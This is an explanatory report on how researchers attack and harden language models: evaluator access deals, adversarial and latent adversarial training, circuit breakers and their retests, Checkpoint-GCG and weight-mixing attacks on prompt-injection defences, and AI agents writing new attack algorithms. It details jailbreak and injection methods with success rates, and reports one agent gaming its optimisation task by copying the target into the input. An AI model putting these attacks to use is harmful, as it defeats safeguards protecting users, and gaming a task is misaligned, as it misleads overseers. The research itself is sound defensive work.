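
In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Anthropic's plan as letting evaluators observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This access may not let them compute gradients, since a company may keep its weights from many of its own employees.

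In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offices, company hardware and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. CNA's report mentions neither weights nor gradients. METR could in principle receive gradients with respect to an input without learning the architecture, but a full set of activations would reveal the number and size of the layers.

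Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions have already limited what METR could publish in a separate review of how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

OpenAI's terms come closer to white-box access. On November 16 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that cover model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation requires. It is unclear from the list whether evaluators can compute gradients on a checkpoint or only send it prompts. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, which normally requires activations, but will mainly monitor and debug training runs. Apollo will check whether models could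 covertly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

METR has asked developers to be open about the limits on evaluators' access. Casper and colleagues had argued that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing those limits. If an evaluator reports that it could not break a model, readers need to know whether it searched with the model's gradients or only typed prompts.

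## Defences trained and tested with gradient attacks

Developers can use soft prompts to make their own models more robust, even though outsiders have little use for them against GPT or Claude. A continuous attack needs only a few passes through the model, so a developer can run it thousands of times during training to teach the model to resist it. Developers can also test finished defences with gradient attacks, and several defences that looked strong in their designers' own tests have failed against them.

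### Training against the worst nearby input

*Adversarial training* means attacking a model while training it and using each attack as a training example. Mądry and colleagues, who hardened image classifiers this way, wrote the goal as a minimum over the weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\right)\right].$$

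Inside the brackets, the attack searches for the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss of the model $f_\theta$. Outside them, training searches for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low under that attack. In practice, training alternates between a few attack steps and one weight update.

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the score $w \cdot x$ is positive, where $w$ is a vector of weights and $x$ is the request's embedding. The embedding is $(2, 1)$, and an attacker can move it by a distance of 1, which lowers the score by at most the length of $w$. With weights of $(1, -1)$, the score can fall from 1 to about −0.41, and the model complies. With weights of $(1, 0)$, it can fall only from 2 to 1, and the model still refuses. Both versions refuse the original request, so a test without attacks doesn't distinguish them, but adversarial training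 favours the second set of weights.

In adversarial training for chatbots, finding the worst input takes the most computation. R2D2, which the HarmBench team published in 2024, runs GCG inside the training loop and saves time by refreshing each attack only once every several steps. Xhonneux and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced GCG with small shifts to the prompt's embeddings. A GCG attack in R2D2 takes 2,565 forward and five backward passes through the model, while their attack takes ten of each. On one high-end GPU, one weight update took about 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with embedding shifts.

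They report that the whole training run used at least 299 times less computation. That ratio matches the total for CAPO, one of their two methods. They list a lower total for the other, CAT, of 234,000 passes, but this doesn't fit the rest of their table. CAT made 780 updates with 64 prompts each, and at 20 passes per prompt that comes to about a million passes. By this count, CAT used about 166 times less computation, which is still enough of a saving to make an impractical method usable.

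Xhonneux and colleagues chose the shift $\delta$ that made a particular harmful answer, $\hat{y}$, most likely. CAT then adjusts the weights to lower

$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u).$$

The first term makes a refusal $y$ more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third uses ordinary conversations, with requests $x_u$ and helpful answers $y_u$, because otherwise the model could do well by refusing everything. Instead of a third term, CAPO compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model, which discourages the trained model from changing too much.

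### Robustness to text, and what it costs

The shifts were only 5% to 10% of the length of an average embedding and, like those in Liu and colleagues' rounding test, may not correspond to any text edit. Training against them still made models more resistant to real text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open-weight models with two to seven billion parameters and attacked them with GCG, the genetic version of AutoDAN, and PAIR. One version of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, trained with CAPO, resisted every attempt.

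They used only 40 HarmBench requests, so even zero successes are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. CAT gave less consistent results. On Zephyr, a chat model based on Mistral, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT and 40% after R2D2, but it still succeeded often on the CAT versions of Phi-3 and Mistral. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same examples without any attack brought no improvement, so the gain came from the perturbations and not just from more safety data.

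If resistance to embedding attacks predicted resistance to GCG, developers could use embedding attacks, which take less compute, for testing as well. Across several versions of Gemma, the researchers found a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under the two attacks. However, their p-value of 0.0075 suggests they compared only four versions, and four versions of one small model are weak evidence for replacing GCG in tests of other models.

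The trained models also became less helpful. Their scores on standard benchmarks dropped somewhat, with CAT scoring marginally lower than R2D2. Larger shifts during training made Gemma safer but less capable, and extreme shifts made it robust but useless.

Standard benchmarks can also hide excessive refusals, because many of them omit the markers that chat software adds, and a model may answer a bare question but refuse it in a real chat. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as HarmBench's harmful ones. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and polite phrasing also got it to answer harmful requests. It had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, whether or not they were harmful. CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer of the harmless requests, although the researchers noticed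 some of the same sensitivity to phrasing when they chatted with these models.

### Perturbing the activations

*Latent adversarial training* applies the same idea deeper in the model. If $h_\theta$ stands for the layers up to a chosen point and $g_\theta$ for the rest, the goal becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\left(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\right)\right].$$

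The attack leaves the input unchanged and shifts the activations that $h_\theta$ produces. Casper, Schulze and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 as a defence against failures that developers have not foreseen. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, its attacks make the right answer less likely without targeting a particular wrong one. In some cases, fine-tuning this way made a language model more likely to stop responding to a trigger that poisoned training data had planted. Removing such a trigger is a different goal from resisting jailbreaks, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would defend against GCG.

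Attacking a later layer can also take less compute, because each step needs passes only through the layers above it. To choose which layer to attack, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, estimated how many variables it takes to describe each layer's activations, relative to the length of the activation vectors. They chose the layer where this ratio was lowest. Perturbations there are more likely to push the activations into regions that ordinary data never reaches, and they expected this to help robustness most.

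The measure picked out the last layer for BERT and RoBERTa. Training took a quarter to a third of the usual GPU time, and robustness on three text-classification tasks improved by about 6% to 29%. A safety filter trained this way correctly identified 97% to 100% of harmful prompts made with GCG. For Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, the measure picked out the first layer, where the method is the same as ordinary adversarial training, so it saves GPU time for classifiers and filters but not for the chatbots.

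### Circuit breakers

Adversarial training improves robustness mainly against attacks that resemble the ones in training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make models robust without training them on attacks. They reasoned that refusal training protects only the beginning of an answer, so once an attack gets past the refusal, nothing stops the model from continuing. They trained the model so that starting to write something harmful would disrupt the activations it needed to continue.

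Let $r(x)$ be the original model's activations on a text and $r'(x)$ those of the model in training. The method uses harmful texts $x_s$, ordinary texts $x_r$ and two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\left(0,\ \cos\left(r(x_s), r'(x_s)\right)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \left\|r(x_r) - r'(x_r)\right\|.$$

If the original activation on a harmful text is $(1, 0)$, changing it to $(0.6, 0.8)$ cuts $\mathcal{L}_s$ from 1 to 0.6, and changing it to $(0, 1)$ cuts $\mathcal{L}_s$ to zero, where it stays if the angle grows past 90 degrees. $\mathcal{L}_r$ keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on $\mathcal{L}_s$ and ends with equal weight on both. For models that already refused well, the researchers removed the harmful requests from the training texts, leaving only the harmful answers, so that the model's refusals would not interfere with the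 training.

They tested the resulting model on HarmBench with attacks not used in its training. The table gives attack success rates and, in the last row, scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation. R2D2 was also built on a Mistral model.

| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
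| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activation attack | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 shows the weakness of training on one kind of attack. GCG seldom broke it, but PAIR's readable prompts succeeded on 59.9% of requests. R2D2's conversation score was also much lower. Circuit breakers lowered the success rate of every attack in the table with almost no loss in conversation score.

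On Mistral with circuit breakers, PAIR succeeded more often than the embedding attack, which is suspicious because PAIR can only send text. PAIR's ability to rewrite the whole request could explain the result, but so could a weak optimiser in the embedding attack. A weak optimiser also explained ARCA's failures on Vicuna.

### The retest

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the optimiser was limiting the embedding attack's success rate, because unconstrained continuous attacks in other fields nearly always succeed. They made three changes to the attack, using the original code and the same judge model. They replaced the ordinary gradient step with the signed step from Schwinn's earlier soft-prompt work, which made the attack less sensitive to the step size. They also started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a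 row of "x" tokens, because models attacked from the x's would produce the target opening and then write more x's. The first two changes raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3.

The third change was to collect an answer after every fifth attack step, giving 20 answers per request, and to count the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. The success rate then reached 100% on both models. This increase reflects a more generous count as well as a stronger attack, so 51.7% is the better figure to compare with the original 9.6%. Even so, the original evaluation had missed most of the attacks that a better optimiser could find. The researchers checked 20 answers from each model by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly labelled harmful, although other answers to the same request were harmful.

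The same attack succeeded on every request to Llama 2, Vicuna and a base version of Mistral, none of which has circuit breakers. A test in which the attack always succeeds can't show whether a defence helps. Circuit breakers might still be harder to beat than ordinary refusal training if the attack had fewer tries or a limit on the size of the vectors.

### Does an attack no user can send refute the defence?

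Zou and colleagues called the embedding attack unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is an unrealistic threat to a closed model. Whether Schwinn and Geisler's result counts against the defence depends on what a developer wants to claim.

Every text prompt corresponds to some sequence of vectors, so an attacker who can choose the vectors directly can do at least as well as one limited to text. A model that withstood a very strong search over vectors would therefore be very hard to break with text. But a successful vector attack may have no equivalent in text. The retest refutes the claim that circuit breakers withstand embedding attacks, but it doesn't settle whether they withstand text attacks, which is what matters to a company that serves its model only through a text interface. The embedding attack is a practical one against the two open-weight models that Zou and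 colleagues released.

Schwinn and Geisler suggest using embedding attacks as a sanity check. A very low success rate with unlimited vectors is so unusual that testers should first suspect a fault in the attack. The check can't measure how safe a closed product is, but here it gave good reason to recheck the text results from the same evaluation.

Those results did not hold up well either. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the attacks in the original evaluation all tried to make the model begin its response with a particular opening. In the post's experiments, the defended model was moderately vulnerable when the attacker chose a different target text. An attack guided by the model's internal activations broke it easily, even when the prompt had to read fluently. Schwinn and Geisler also mention ongoing tests by others in which simple manual jailbreaks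 worked.

Huang and colleagues tested their IRIS text suffixes on the same defended Llama 3. A single suffix succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests, and at least one of 50 suffixes worked on 65%. The 25% is ten times the 2.5% they report for GCG, even though GCG had white-box access to the defended model and IRIS had less access. However, they copied the GCG figure from the circuit-breaker paper and did not try to improve GCG's result themselves. The 25% also comes from the version of IRIS that starts from a human-written prompt and searches without gradients.

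Gradients could still help once the loss was better. On AdvBench, IRIS succeeded on 74% of requests to the defended Llama 3 when it used GCG as its search method, compared with 46% for the version that starts from a human-written prompt. GCG's low original success rate therefore reflects the target it usually optimizes for more than it reflects gradient search in general.

The test is limited evidence about closed models because the researchers built the suffixes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model that Zou and colleagues had added circuit breakers to when making the target. Outsiders have no comparable source model for GPT or Claude. But the close relationship between source and target can't fully explain the transfer, because the suffixes built on Llama 3 with IRIS and GCG also worked on 90% of AdvBench requests to the defended Mistral model.

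### Following the defence through its checkpoints

Other developers have trained models to resist prompt injection. StruQ separates the user's instruction from outside data with special delimiters, then fine-tunes the model to ignore instructions in the data. SecAlign trains the same behaviour with preference optimisation, rewarding responses to the user's instruction over responses to the injected one. Both reported low or near-zero success rates for GCG attacks.

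Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, tested whether GCG had merely started its search in the wrong place. GCG's success depends heavily on its starting point, which is usually a row of exclamation marks. Developers save checkpoints as fine-tuning gradually changes a model, and the early ones are still easy to attack. The paper's method, Checkpoint-GCG, finds a suffix that works on an early checkpoint, uses it as the starting point for attacking the next one, and repeats this until it reaches the finished model.

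Attacking each fine-tuning checkpoint in turn can help because the solution for one gives GCG a nearby starting point for the next. Suppose that suffixes lie on a line and that GCG can find a model's weak point only if it starts within a distance of 1. Fine-tuning moves the undefended model's weak point from 0 to 5, so a search on the finished model that starts at 0 fails. If the checkpoints have weak points at 1, 2, 3 and 4, GCG can move from each one to the next and reach 5.

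In the main tests, the injected instruction told the model to print the word "Hacked", and an attack succeeded if the reply began with that word. With a separate suffix for each of 50 prompts, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded up to 100% of the time against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. Standard GCG reached 6% on Llama 3 with SecAlign and improved only marginally when given as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG, so the extra computation does not explain the difference. In a smaller test with 20 different injected instructions, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded 80% of the time and standard GCG 15%.

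A prompt injector usually doesn't know what the user will ask, so a universal suffix is the more realistic danger. Yang and colleagues optimised one on ten prompts and tested it on 198 others. It worked on 75.3% of them, while the suffix from standard GCG worked on none, even with the larger budget. Success was lower on a different collection of tasks. The attack also only had to make the model print one word, which is easier than making an agent misuse a tool, so the 75.3% is not an estimate of how often a real assistant would send an email for an attacker.

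A customer doesn't have a provider's checkpoints, but the weaknesses they reveal can be open to others. If an attacker has the weights of the undefended model, $\theta_0$, and of the defended one, $\theta_C$, they can create substitutes for the missing checkpoints by mixing the two:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_C, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. With 51 mixtures of the old and new weights, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts, about as often as with real checkpoints. Releasing only the final weights therefore gives little protection if the undefended model is also public.

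The suffixes also transferred to a closely related model. The researchers built a universal suffix on Llama 3 with SecAlign and tested it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had trained with an improved form of the same defence. Without using that model's weights, they succeeded 63.9% of the time. Five further GCG steps on the target raised this to 78.3%, while 5,000 steps from a standard GCG suffix achieved nothing. Suffixes built on Mistral and Qwen succeeded 0% of the time, which fits the poor transfer between model families in many earlier tests.

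For closed models, the method is mainly a tool for the developer. Yang and colleagues note that OpenAI uses related training in GPT-4o mini and the GPT-5 series to teach the models to rank instructions by their source. Only OpenAI has those models' checkpoints. Hofer and colleagues failed to transfer GCG injections to GPT-5, but an internal audit might still find a suffix that works. If it does, the developer can add the suffix to the training data and repeat the process.

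### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Checkpoint-GCG gives an existing algorithm a better starting point. *Claudini* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the improvement of the algorithms themselves. AI coding agents started with a library of more than 30 published attacks and their results. Each agent wrote a new version of the optimisation program that searches for attack prompts, ran it on a fixed computing budget, checked the loss and tried again.

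In the practice task, which was unrelated to safety, the program had to find 15 input tokens that made an open-weight model produce ten randomly chosen tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so in theory a program can do well only by optimising well. One agent, GPT-5.5, found that it could copy the target into the starting input, which lowered the loss without improving the algorithm. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison.

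To make the baseline fair, a standard tuning program tried 100 combinations of settings for each of the 25 best published methods. On new random targets for Qwen 2.5, the best tuned method had an average loss of 2.45, and the best method from Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.26.

Claude's method was a relaxed attack built on ADC, a 2024 algorithm that starts with a mixture of many tokens at each position and gradually narrows it down. ADC runs several searches from different starting points. If their losses are averaged, each search's gradient shrinks as the number of searches grows, and so do its steps unless the learning rate is raised. Claude's version adds the losses instead, so changing the number of searches no longer requires changing the learning rate. It also rescales the gradients that pass through certain layers. Its success adds to the evidence that the poor results of GBDA and PEZ were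 not due to a limit of relaxation itself.

The researchers then used the programs for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which is much larger than the 8B version but has the same kind of defence. The goal was to make the model print "Hacked", as in Yang and colleagues' tests.

| Source of the attack algorithm | Success on Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|
| Best published method, after tuning | 82% |
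| GPT-5.5 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% |

The agents had developed these algorithms on Qwen, Llama 2 and Gemma models and had never optimised them for Meta-SecAlign or for prompt injection. The attack on Meta-SecAlign reused the algorithm but computed new gradients on that model and searched for new tokens. The 100% is therefore a white-box result and does not show whether a suffix made on one model would work on another, or on a closed service. *Claudini* also states that its methods need gradients from the target. In a separate experiment, agents produced methods that beat the published ones against an open-weight safety classifier.

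The test covered 50 instructions, so 100% is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 94%. The 82% matters at least as much for judging the defence, because published algorithms, once tuned, could already break Meta-SecAlign most of the time. A low attack success rate for GCG with its default settings was therefore a poor measure of robustness.

Nearly all the agents' progress came from combining published techniques and adjusting their settings, and the library was essential. When Claude started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss during development was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. Recombined attacks can still break a defence. The researchers propose that any new defence should survive this kind of automated attack before anyone believes its robustness claims. The developer of a closed model could run this test internally.

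### Attacks without gradients

A defence can withstand gradient search and still fail against other methods. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with methods adapted to each defence. Yang and colleagues write that these methods included evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and human testers. They add that such attacks, which don't need checkpoints, have since broken the defences Yang's team had audited. *Claudini* cites the same work as breaking both models' safety training and a range of protections around them.

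The results in this section also suggest that GCG is not the strongest attack to test with. PAIR uses no gradients, yet its readable prompts succeeded about twice as often as GCG on Mistral with circuit breakers and three times as often on Llama 3. When Yang and colleagues ran their checkpoint method with BEAST, which doesn't use gradients either, BEAST's success rate rose from 0% to 80%, so much of the benefit in their audit came from where the search started. If a developer reports only that GCG failed, the model may still be vulnerable to prompts written by a skilled person or another language model, or to a search from a better starting point.
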